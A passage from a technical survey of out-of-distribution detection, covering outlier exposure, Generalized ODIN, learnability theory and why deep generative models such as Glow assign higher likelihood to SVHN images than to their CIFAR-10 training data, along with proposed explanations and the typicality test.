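| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |
| Places365 | 69 other scene types | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The method brings almost no gain on two of the pairs with new but similar classes but large gains on the others, so similarity to the training data does not by itself explain where it fails.

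### Does the auxiliary set cover the test outliers in advance?

Outlier exposure may work because a large enough auxiliary set already contains something like the test outliers. The precautions do not fully rule this out. CIFAR-100 is a subset of Tiny Images, and removing its pictures leaves other web pictures of apples and bottles. A CIFAR-10 classifier has therefore probably been trained on the kinds of object in CIFAR-100 that are later used as unknowns. The jump from 72.8% to 97.9% on TinyImageNet may have the same explanation, because the auxiliary pictures and the test outliers both come from ImageNet. The auxiliary set, which is not a scene collection, helped very little on the 69 scene types.

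Other results count against the view that coverage explains the gains. The house-number classifier was trained with only ordinary web pictures as outliers, yet its AUROC against a set of icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. Detection did not improve for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, as it should have if coverage were enough, since both datasets were drawn from Tiny Images.

The variety of the auxiliary set matters more than its size. Hendrycks's team found that exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, hardly improved on the baseline. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes, AUPR averaged 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using 50,000 images from Tiny Images worked almost as well as using many more.

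Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* that classifiers trained with auxiliary outliers still overfit to them. In a two-dimensional illustration with three ID classes, a model trained on ten clusters of outliers flagged only part of the surrounding space as OOD, while one trained on 1,000 clusters flagged more of it.

They also derived an upper bound on a detector's error, one term of which reflects the difference between auxiliary and real outliers. Many detectors may fit the ID data and the auxiliary outliers equally well but classify inputs unlike either differently. The term measures how far the worst of these detectors is from the best possible one. Adding a new class of outliers rules out some of them, so the worst that remains is no worse than before. The proof concerns only the bound, and reducing an upper bound does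 not guarantee a lower error.

Since varied outliers are expensive to collect, Yao's team made new ones by blending pairs from the existing set:

x̂ = λ · x_1 + (1 − λ) · x_2

Here λ is the blending weight, between 0 and 1. They report relative improvements in FPR95 over advanced earlier methods of 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100. They assume that a blend belongs to neither of the original classes, which seems reasonable. But a blend of a bridge and an apple is not much like a new object that a camera might record, so blending can't fully replace collecting varied real images.

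The 2018 and 2024 results suggest that broad auxiliary data help with many outliers that the training set does not contain, but how much they help with a given kind depends on the auxiliary set. An operator can't easily check this for outliers nobody has yet collected.

### Generalized ODIN

Hsu's team used no outliers because they thought any choice of outliers could bias the detector. Their method, Generalized ODIN, changes the classifier's last layer and how ODIN chooses its perturbation.

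The change to the last layer starts from an explanation of overconfidence. A classifier's probabilities assume that the input is ID. Writing d_in for "the input is ID", the rule of conditional probability gives

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

If an outlier has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a dog, the classifier's probability for "dog" is 0.09 / 0.10 = 90%. A detector could use either of the two low probabilities to flag the outlier, but an ordinary classifier outputs only their ratio.

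Hsu and colleagues therefore built a classifier whose logits are themselves ratios:

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

The function g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the network's last features, and h_i(x) measures how well those features match class i. Of the three measures tried for h_i(x), the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned class vector was the most robust. Training uses only the ordinary classification loss on ID data. At test time, the detection score is the largest h_i(x) and does not use the class probabilities.

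The cosine version shows why the network needs both h_i(x) and g(x). A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with ten classes and no division the top probability could never exceed about 45%. Dividing by a small g(x) makes the logits large enough for confident answers. Hsu's team expected h_i(x) to rise for typical images, and g(x) to shrink where h_i(x) could not rise, since either change lowers the loss. They say that the ratio structure encourages g(x) to estimate the probability that an input is ID, but does not guarantee it. One can also read g(x) as a temperature, like ODIN's, that the network sets separately for each image.

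Hsu's team kept ODIN's perturbation step but chose its size ε using only ID images. They tried six values between 0.0025 and 0.08 and picked the one that gave held-out ID images the highest total score after the step. Like the original ODIN, this method relies on the step raising ID scores more than outlier scores, so it would miss an outlier whose score rises just as much.

The table gives the share of outliers each detector catches when it accepts 95% of ID images. All the networks are DenseNets. The results for detectors tuned on the test outliers come from the paper by Lee's team that introduced the Mahalanobis detector. The two "no outliers" columns replace the tuned settings with fixed or equal ones and use the new choice of ε.

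| Training set | Test outliers | ODIN, tuned on test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | ODIN, no outliers | Mahalanobis, no outliers | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 92.4% | 95.0% | 51.9% | 90.9% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.2% | 97.2% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.2% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 42.6% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 82.0% | 93.3% |
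| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.2% | 91.4% | 64.0% | 82.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.6% | 82.5% | 35.3% | 43.3% | 77.0% |

Generalized ODIN beat tuned ODIN on all six pairs and the tuned Mahalanobis detector on five. Without tuning on outliers, ODIN did much worse on CIFAR-10 but better on two of the CIFAR-100 pairs. Removing the tuning should not help, so the gain suggests that differences between the trained networks account for part of the gaps. When the network was a ResNet, the tuned Mahalanobis detector did slightly better than Generalized ODIN. Unlike a post-hoc detector, Generalized ODIN requires a new classifier, which was about one to three percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

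The test outliers did affect the method indirectly, because Hsu's team chose the cosine version after comparing three variants on the same eight outlier sets used for the main results. This is much milder than fitting weights to every dataset, but the published figures are not quite those of a method fixed before anyone saw the test outliers.

A harder experiment used DomainNet, which has 345 classes of images in the form of photographs, sketches, diagrams and quick drawings. The classifier learned from photographs of 173 classes. Generalized ODIN, which needs no outlier samples, reached an AUROC of 96.9% against quick drawings of those same classes, compared with 78.8% for the MSP baseline. Against photographs of the other 172 classes, where the classes were new but the style was the same, it scored 69.8%, below MSP's 75.1%.

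### When detection is learnable

Some of these failures might come from poor methods, and others might be unavoidable. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which describes when more data bring a learner close to the best result it can achieve.

In their set-up the learner receives n labelled ID examples and no outliers. It must then sort new inputs into the K known classes or an extra class, "outlier". A domain is one ID distribution paired with one outlier distribution, mixed in some proportion. The theory considers a whole set of domains that the learner might face, and a fixed set H of classifiers that it may choose from. Let R(h) be the average loss of classifier h in a domain. Detection is learnable if there is a single learning method whose chosen classifier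 h_S, for every domain in the set, satisfies

average over training sets of [R(h_S) − lowest R(h) in H] ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to serve all the domains. Since the proportion of outliers is unknown, Fang's team mainly study sets of domains in which it can take any value.

Training a detector without the test outliers is demanding because two domains with the same in-distribution data but different outliers produce the same training examples. A single classifier therefore has to perform nearly as well as the best one for each domain.

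Under mild assumptions, the best detector cannot be learned from the training data when ID data and outliers overlap. Suppose that ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that outliers are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.8, and that all mistakes count equally. A fifth of each group lies between 0.8 and 1, where the two cannot be told apart. If 10% of inputs are outliers, the best rule accepts that region and makes mistakes on 2% of inputs. If 90% are outliers, the best rule flags it. The proportion of outliers cannot be learned from the training data, so neither can the best rule, however much data there is.

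Fang and colleagues turn this into a test called the linear condition. Let R_in and R_out be the loss on ID data and on outliers, and let α be the share of outliers. The condition is that, for every α,

lowest [(1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)] = (1 − α) · lowest R_in(h) + α · lowest R_out(h)

The condition holds when a single classifier can be best on both groups. In the example, accepting everything gives R_in = 0 and flagging everything gives R_out = 0, so the right-hand side is zero. No rule achieves zero on both, so the left-hand side is positive and the condition fails. They use this to prove that detection is not learnable over the set of all domains, unless all classifiers in H accept and flag exactly the same inputs.

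Ruling out overlap between ID data and outliers does not guarantee that detection is learnable. Detection is still not learnable over all domains without overlap if H can flag any given input as an outlier, its classifiers can accept unlimited numbers of inputs as ID, and it has finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a set of classifiers can divide points into two groups. Roughly, classifiers with limited flexibility can't draw every possible boundary between ID data and outliers, so the learner may face an outlier distribution that needs a boundary they can't draw. In ordinary classification, finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible.

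Several further conditions make detection learnable again:

- The number of possible inputs is finite, ID data and outliers do not overlap, and the network is large enough. Fang's team prove this for fully connected networks, including those scored with MSP or ODIN's temperature.
- There are only finitely many possible ID distributions, and for each of them a single classifier comes arbitrarily close to the best on the ID data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. For bounded inputs this condition is both necessary and sufficient.
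- All outliers lie more than some fixed distance τ from the ID data, inputs fill a closed and bounded region, and the ID classes are themselves learnable. With enough training data, every ID input is then close to a training example and no outlier is, so a nearest-neighbour detector works.

The finite-input condition holds for digital images, but the guarantee it gives is very weak. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible 32 by 32 colour images with 256 levels per pixel value, a number about 7,400 digits long. A learner that accepts only images it has already seen and flags all others would meet the definition. Its error shrinks to zero only when the training set covers nearly all the ID images that could occur, which will never happen.

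The distance condition is closer to practice and corresponds to far-OOD detection. Fang's team say that overlap may make near-OOD detection unlearnable, and they leave a theory of that case open. The theorems rule out a method that is guaranteed to succeed against all outliers, whatever the ID data. They do not show that detection is impossible for a particular pair such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, because nobody has established that the two overlap in the sense required, and a method that handles one pair does not have to handle every domain in a large set. The theorems also concern learners that see no outliers, so they do not rule out gains from auxiliary data.

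Practical detectors usually rank inputs instead of making a fixed decision. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to AUROC, which measures the quality of such a ranking, and again proved impossibility over all domains and, under certain conditions, over domains without overlap.

The requirement that one ε(n) hold for every domain is easier to question. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish this uniform learnability from a non-uniform kind, in which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. They show that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker definition, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. This weaker guarantee is less useful to an operator, who would not know in advance how much data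 a particular case requires.

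## Generative models that rate outliers as more likely than their training data

Most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier. A generative model instead learns the distribution of the images themselves, so it needs neither class labels nor outlier samples. It computes a probability density p(x) for each image x, and a detector can flag images whose density is low. In 2018 several groups tested this on the usual dataset pairs and found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs.

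### The case for flagging low density

Researchers usually trace density-based outlier detection to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Engineers found it hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine industrial use, and Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of errors. He tested a numerical measure of novelty on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. The argument for using density is that a network has seen few training examples in a low-density region, so its answers there deserve little trust.

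A model of p(x) also has to account for every pixel in an image, whereas a classifier may use only some of them. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, imagine a classifier that labels its training images perfectly from the first pixel alone. It would give confident answers to any image with a familiar first pixel, whatever the rest showed.

The way these models learn also seemed to favour the idea. Training maximises the average log-likelihood of the training images, and this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution p is from the true one p*:

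KL(p*, p) = −(average of log p(x) over the data) − (entropy of p*)

The entropy does not depend on the model, so only the first term matters. Since a density must integrate to 1 over all possible images, raising it on the training images lowers it elsewhere. It seemed reasonable to expect lower density on house numbers, although the formula does not require this.

### Three kinds of generative model

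A PixelCNN is an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · p(x_3 | x_1, x_2) · ...

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from that code. The exact likelihood it assigns to an image is hard to compute, so researchers use a lower bound instead.

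A flow converts an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length, using a function f that can be run backwards. The designer chooses a simple density p_z for z, usually a standard normal distribution, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here ∂f/∂x is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. Suppose that x is a single number, f(x) = 2x and z is standard normal. The density of z at 0 is 0.40, and f doubles lengths, so the density of x at 0 is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. Without the factor of 2, the density of x would integrate to only a half.

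For an image with thousands of pixel values, a general determinant would be very expensive to compute. Flows avoid this with coupling layers, which split the input into two halves, a and b, and change only one of them:

a' = exp(s(b)) · a + t(b), b' = b

The scale s and the shift t are neural networks. Anyone who knows b' can recompute both and recover a, and the log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s(b). Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal introduced in 2018, stacks many such layers and mixes the channels between them with small linear maps called 1×1 convolutions.

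Papers usually report the likelihood in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR or SVHN image and 784 for an MNIST image. A lower score means a more likely image. A model that treated all 256 levels of every pixel value as equally likely would score 8.

### What Glow gave house numbers

The fullest study is *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018). They trained a version of Glow that was small enough for one GPU and modelled CIFAR-10 nearly as well as the original (3.46 bits per dimension against 3.35). They then measured the likelihood it assigned to test images from datasets it had not been trained on.

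| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

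The difference between 3.464 and 2.389 is about 3,300 bits per image. By average log-likelihood, the CIFAR-10 model therefore rated house numbers as about 2^3,300 times more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10's own training and test images differ by only about 240 bits, so overfitting cannot explain much of the 3,300-bit gap. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, the gap is about 880 bits per image.

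The CIFAR-10 model gave house numbers a lower likelihood than a model trained on them did, by about 1,000 bits per image (2.389 against 2.057 bits per dimension), so it had learned something specific to its own data. But this difference was much smaller than the likelihood advantage that house numbers had over photographs.

A few extreme images could have distorted the averages, so Nalisnick's team also plotted histograms. In both pairs, the outliers' whole distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than its training data. When they trained it on ImageNet, it gave SVHN much higher likelihoods than ImageNet's own images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher ones.

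The effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST, so in these cases low likelihood correctly signalled outliers. An experimenter who tested only these two pairs would have concluded that the method was sound.

The reversal also appeared in Real NVP, an earlier flow than Glow, and in a PixelCNN and a VAE on both CIFAR-10 against SVHN and FashionMNIST against MNIST. Nalisnick's team left out generative adversarial networks because there was no settled way to compute their likelihoods.

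### Flat grey images, ensembles and early stopping

Among the inputs tested, blank squares were the most likely. A grey square with every pixel at 128 scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, and an all-black square scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST model (lower means more likely). Random noise scored 15.773 and 8.686, respectively, worse than the 8 bits of a model that gives every pixel value equal probability. A density threshold would therefore catch noise easily but accept a blank square. Some of the earliest detector tests used noise as an outlier set, and this method would have looked perfect on them.

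Nalisnick's team then trained five Glows from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, since averaging several classifiers is known to reduce overconfidence. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN barely changed. But this is a weak test of averaging, because when the models' likelihoods differ by hundreds of bits, the largest almost entirely determines the average. Choi and colleagues got much better detection from five Glows by using the disagreement among them.

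Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had lower bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 throughout the CIFAR-10 model's training.

### Is the volume term responsible?

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent term, log p_z(f(x)), and a volume term, the log-determinant. Nalisnick's team plotted the two separately for the CIFAR-10 model. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as the older view would predict. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, by more than enough to give SVHN the higher total.

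This made the volume term the likely cause of the reversal, and there was also a theoretical reason to distrust it. Training rewards a large determinant, and therefore a function f that is sensitive to small changes in the image. Many earlier papers on neural networks had penalised this sensitivity, because small changes are often noise. The published code for Glow limits the problem by keeping the scaling factor in each coupling layer below 1, so that the scaling can only shrink volumes. Nalisnick's team reported that this did not remove the reversal.

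Removing the scale s from Glow's coupling layers, while keeping the shift t and the 1×1 convolutions, makes the volume term constant. The determinant then depends only on the convolution weights and is the same for every image. This version of Glow still gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training set. The reversal therefore does not require a varying volume term, though that term was the larger contributor in the ordinary model.

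Choi and colleagues inferred from SVHN's higher likelihood that a flow places SVHN images closer to the origin of the latent space than its training images. This follows if the volume term is constant, but it need not hold for an ordinary Glow. In Nalisnick's model, the latent term was slightly lower for SVHN, so SVHN images lay slightly farther from the origin on average.

### The variance explanation

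Nalisnick's team proposed that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them.

To see why that would matter, suppose that a single pixel value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, and that the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its average log-density on any data with mean 0 is −0.92 minus half the variance of those data. The training data get −1.42, while outliers with variance 0.25 get −1.04. The outliers score 0.375 natural-log units (0.54 bits) higher even though the model has no error. Over 3,072 independent values like this one, the gap would be about 1,660 bits.

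The general argument starts from a Taylor expansion of the model's log-density around a point x_0. Let g be its gradient there and H the matrix of its second derivatives:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x_0) + gᵀ(x − x_0) + ½ (x − x_0)ᵀ H (x − x_0)

Averaging this over the outliers q and over the training data p*, and subtracting, cancels the first term:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ gᵀ(mean of q − mean of p*) + ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

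Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices around x_0, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If both datasets have mean x_0, the gradient term is zero and only the difference in spread remains.

In a constant-volume flow, the volume term has no derivatives, so H comes entirely from the latent density. For a normal latent density with variance σ², Nalisnick's team obtained a diagonal entry of −α_c²/σ² for every pixel value in colour channel c, where α_c is a number that depends on the convolution weights. The difference then becomes

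E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR-10[log p(x)] ≈ (1/(2σ²)) · sum over c of α_c² · (V_c(CIFAR-10) − V_c(SVHN))

V_c is the variance of channel c added up over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the three channels it is 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN. The sum in the formula is therefore

12.3 · α_1² + 6.5 · α_2² + 14.5 · α_3²

A square cannot be negative, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood for any weights, except in degenerate cases where the difference is zero. This fits the failure of the ensemble and the flat training curves, because neither different weights nor less training would change the sign. It also fits the asymmetry between datasets, since the same formula makes CIFAR-10 less likely than SVHN under a model trained on SVHN, as the experiment found. The order of the ImageNet results fits too, because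 ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets compared and SVHN the smallest.

The derivation depends on several assumptions, some of them strong:

- *The expansion is accurate over whole datasets.* A second-order expansion is reliable only near x_0, and real images can lie far from the average image. Nalisnick's team call the approximation crude.
- *The two means are equal.* They checked this for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and found that no pixel position differed by as much as 38 levels out of 256. That is close, though a difference of 38 levels would not be negligible.
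- *The volume is constant.* This excludes the ordinary Glow and Real NVP.
- *Pixel values are uncorrelated.* The derivation treats both covariance matrices as diagonal, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.
- *The shifts do not affect the second derivatives.* In a single coupling layer the shift t(b) does not depend on a. Once layers are stacked, the shifted values enter the next layer's networks, so the second derivatives of f are not exactly zero. In effect the derivation treats the flow as a linear map.
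- *The latent density is log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere. The normal, Laplace and logistic distributions all satisfy this.

In the simplified formula, the result holds for any parameter setting. This is less certain for a real constant-volume Glow because of the fifth assumption, and there the experiment is better evidence than the algebra.

The formula also does not directly apply to the models that produced the most quoted numbers. The 2.389 bits per dimension came from an ordinary Glow with a varying volume term, and the PixelCNN and the VAE are not flows. Nalisnick's team point out that the formula does not apply to Choi's Glow models either, because their volume term also varies. The variance explanation may still be roughly right for all of these models, since they all show the reversal on the same dataset pairs, but the evidence for that is the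 pattern across datasets rather than the formula.

Nalisnick's team also tested the effect of variance directly by moving every pixel value in existing images towards 128, which makes the pictures greyer without changing what they show. The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. Taken to the limit, this procedure produces the uniform grey square that had the highest likelihood of all. The experiment shows that lowering contrast is enough to raise the likelihood, but not that variance fully explains SVHN's advantage, because greying a picture also flattens its edges and textures, which feature in other explanations.

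### Other observations from the same period

Choi and Jang had independently noticed the same reversal, also with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found it with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Both teams reported the AUROC of the likelihood as a detector score. The likelihoods in the table come from a single model trained on CIFAR-10, with no correction applied. A dash means the team did not report results for that outlier set.

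| Outliers | AUROC, Glow (Choi and colleagues) | AUROC, PixelCNN++ (Hendrycks's team) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 52.4% |
| Textures | – | 69.4% |
| Places365 scenes | – | 74.8% |
| CelebA faces | 75.6% | – |
| LSUN scenes | – | 76.4% |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 | 93.8% | – |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |

On SVHN, both models did far worse than chance, while the MSP baseline had scored 91.8% in experiments by Hendrycks's team. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise Glow's SVHN score from 7.5% to 92.5% but lower its score on shrunken ImageNet from 93.8% to 6.2%. Someone who knew the outliers would be house numbers could choose the rule that works for them, but that would again be tuning on the test outliers.

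PixelCNN++ performed close to chance on the near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Choi's Glow was also near chance, at 50.6%, when the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, whereas ODIN reached 84.2%. Turning a photograph upside down makes its content unusual but leaves its contrast and overall colours the same. These results support the suggestion by Nalisnick's team that the models capture low-level image statistics more than what the images show.

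The FashionMNIST case was milder in Choi's experiments. A VAE trained on FashionMNIST scored 42.3% against MNIST, somewhat worse than chance, while one trained on MNIST scored 100% against FashionMNIST. The FashionMNIST model's reconstructions of handwritten digits were barely recognisable, yet its pixel-by-pixel error was about the same on digits as on clothes.

Density estimation did detect outliers in a problem without images. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on normal credit-card transactions, and its likelihood separated them from fraudulent ones with an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 99.1% for a classifier trained on examples of fraud. The evidence against the method therefore applies more to particular pairs of image datasets than to density estimation in general.

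Shafaei and colleagues included PixelCNN++ in their three-dataset test, where a threshold on its likelihood had "surprisingly low accuracy" and did worse than random guessing in some settings. The models were good, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 reached 2.98 bits per dimension, close to the published 2.92. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, a much simpler method, beat PixelCNN++ on every dataset. This is related evidence but not the same finding, because SVHN was not among their datasets and OD-test accuracies depend on the threshold as well as the score.

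They suspected that the network estimates likelihood well only near its training data and unreliably elsewhere. Unreliable estimates would explain poor detection, but they don't by themselves explain why three types of model all give high likelihoods to almost all of SVHN. That pattern looks more like a regular property of the data than random error.

### SVHN's training and test images differ

Most of these experiments use SVHN. Years later, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) showed in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that the dataset's official training and test images do not come from the same distribution.

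Xiao's team measured the difference between SVHN's training and test images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through an ImageNet classifier, fits a normal distribution to each set's features and computes the distance between the two distributions. The FID was 3.3 between two separate groups of 10,000 SVHN training images, and 16.7 between a group of training images and a group of test images. For CIFAR-10, both figures were 5.2, as expected when the split is random. After the team pooled and reshuffled SVHN's two sets, both of its figures were 3.3.

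A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and a VAE were trained on SVHN's official training images, and both gave the test images a higher likelihood than the training images. A second VAE did the same until it began to overfit. A model normally assigns slightly higher likelihood to its training images, as Glow did on CIFAR-10, and reshuffling SVHN restored that order. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the test set covers part of the same range as the training set but contains a higher proportion of easy images. Classifiers were almost unaffected, which may be why the fault went unnoticed.

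This fault most directly affects comparisons where SVHN is the in-distribution dataset. Glow's 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images is probably lower than it would be on a fair sample of its training data. The fault probably also makes SVHN-trained models look somewhat better at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 than they are, because the SVHN test images have unusually high likelihoods.

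The effect of the split when SVHN is the outlier set can only be inferred, because Xiao's team trained their models only on SVHN and its reshuffled version. If the easy images are also easy for a model trained on CIFAR-10, the 2.389 figure overstates how likely such a model finds house numbers as a whole, and the AUROCs of 7.5% and 15.8% are somewhat too low. The split seems unlikely to account for a gap of more than one bit per dimension, and it doesn't affect the results for MNIST against FashionMNIST or ImageNet against CIFAR.

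### The reversal in newer models

Recent papers still report this effect. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) shows Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA again assigning higher likelihood to SVHN than to their training data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) starts from the observation that flows often rate outliers as more likely, and *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) calls the likelihoods of deep generative models "notoriously unreliable" for OOD detection. Both 2026 papers propose new fixes, so the earlier ones have evidently not settled the matter.

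Better generative models have not removed the difficulty either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a much more recent type of image generator, can "fail catastrophically" at OOD detection. Another of the paper's experiments gradually replaced the fitted covariance in the model behind the Mahalanobis detector with the identity matrix. This worsened the model's fit to the ID data but improved detection throughout.

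The same paper gives a one-dimensional example in which the ID data are normal with mean 0, the outliers are normal with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The exact density of the ID data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 would rank inputs almost purely by value, lowest first, and reach about 92%. A perfect density estimator therefore does worse than a wrong one in this example, although Shafaei and colleagues had written that a perfect estimator could solve the outlier problem.

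Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, attribute the failure of likelihood-based detection to computing likelihoods on pixels. They instead used a diffusion model to compute likelihoods on the features of a pre-trained network, and report detection on a par with the best current methods.

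## Explanations and repairs for the likelihood failure

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups replaced the raw likelihood with a score computed from it, and most reported that a model trained on CIFAR-10 could then flag images of house numbers. Other researchers tried to explain why the raw likelihood fails, and their explanations help show why several repairs worked on house numbers but not on CIFAR-100. One early explanation relies on a property of high-dimensional distributions.

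### Where samples fall in 3,072 dimensions

Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR image. The log-density of a point x is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, yet samples almost never fall near it. The squared distance is a sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. A sample therefore lies about √3,072 = 55.4 from the origin, and some 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8.

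The volume of the shell of points at distance r from the origin is proportional to r^3,071. Going from r = 27.7 to r = 55.4 multiplies that volume by about e^2,129, while the density falls only by a factor of e^1,152, so the outer shell holds far more of the probability. At the typical distance, the log-density is 1,536 nats (natural-log units) lower than at the origin, or 0.72 bits per dimension.

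Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, imagined such a distribution centred on a uniform grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it. Similarly, they never saw their FashionMNIST model generate the all-black image to which it had assigned such high likelihood. They conjectured that images of house numbers also lie where density is high but samples do not fall.

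The *typical set* of a distribution contains the inputs whose negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small ε. For the normal distribution above, the left-hand side is half of |3,072 − ‖x‖²|. This is zero at a distance of 55.4 and 1,536 at the origin.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick's team turned this definition into a test for a batch of M inputs:

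1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M held-out ID images and record how far each batch's average −log p(x) lies from H. The 99th percentile of these distances becomes the threshold.
3. Flag a new batch if its distance exceeds the threshold.

The test is two-sided, so a batch can fail for being too likely or too unlikely. The table gives the share of outlier batches that the test flagged with Glow models. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of in-distribution batches.

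| Glow trained on | Outliers | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |

Larger batches help because averaging removes much of the variation between images. But each batch came entirely from one dataset, and an operator who receives a single odd image among normal ones doesn't have a batch like that.

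An outlier with an ordinary likelihood passes the test. In the normal distribution, consider the point whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 coordinates are zero. Its squared distance from the origin is 3,072, so its density matches that of a typical sample and its test statistic is zero. No real sample would look like this, because a standard normal coordinate practically never reaches even 10.

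The same thing happened with images. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, almost the same range of likelihoods as FashionMNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches even with 25 images per batch. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 99% of pairs of NotMNIST images. For a Glow trained on CelebA faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images peaked in nearly the same place as those of faces, and the average for CIFAR images was closer to H than the average for new faces. No threshold on this statistic could have flagged the CIFAR images while accepting the faces.

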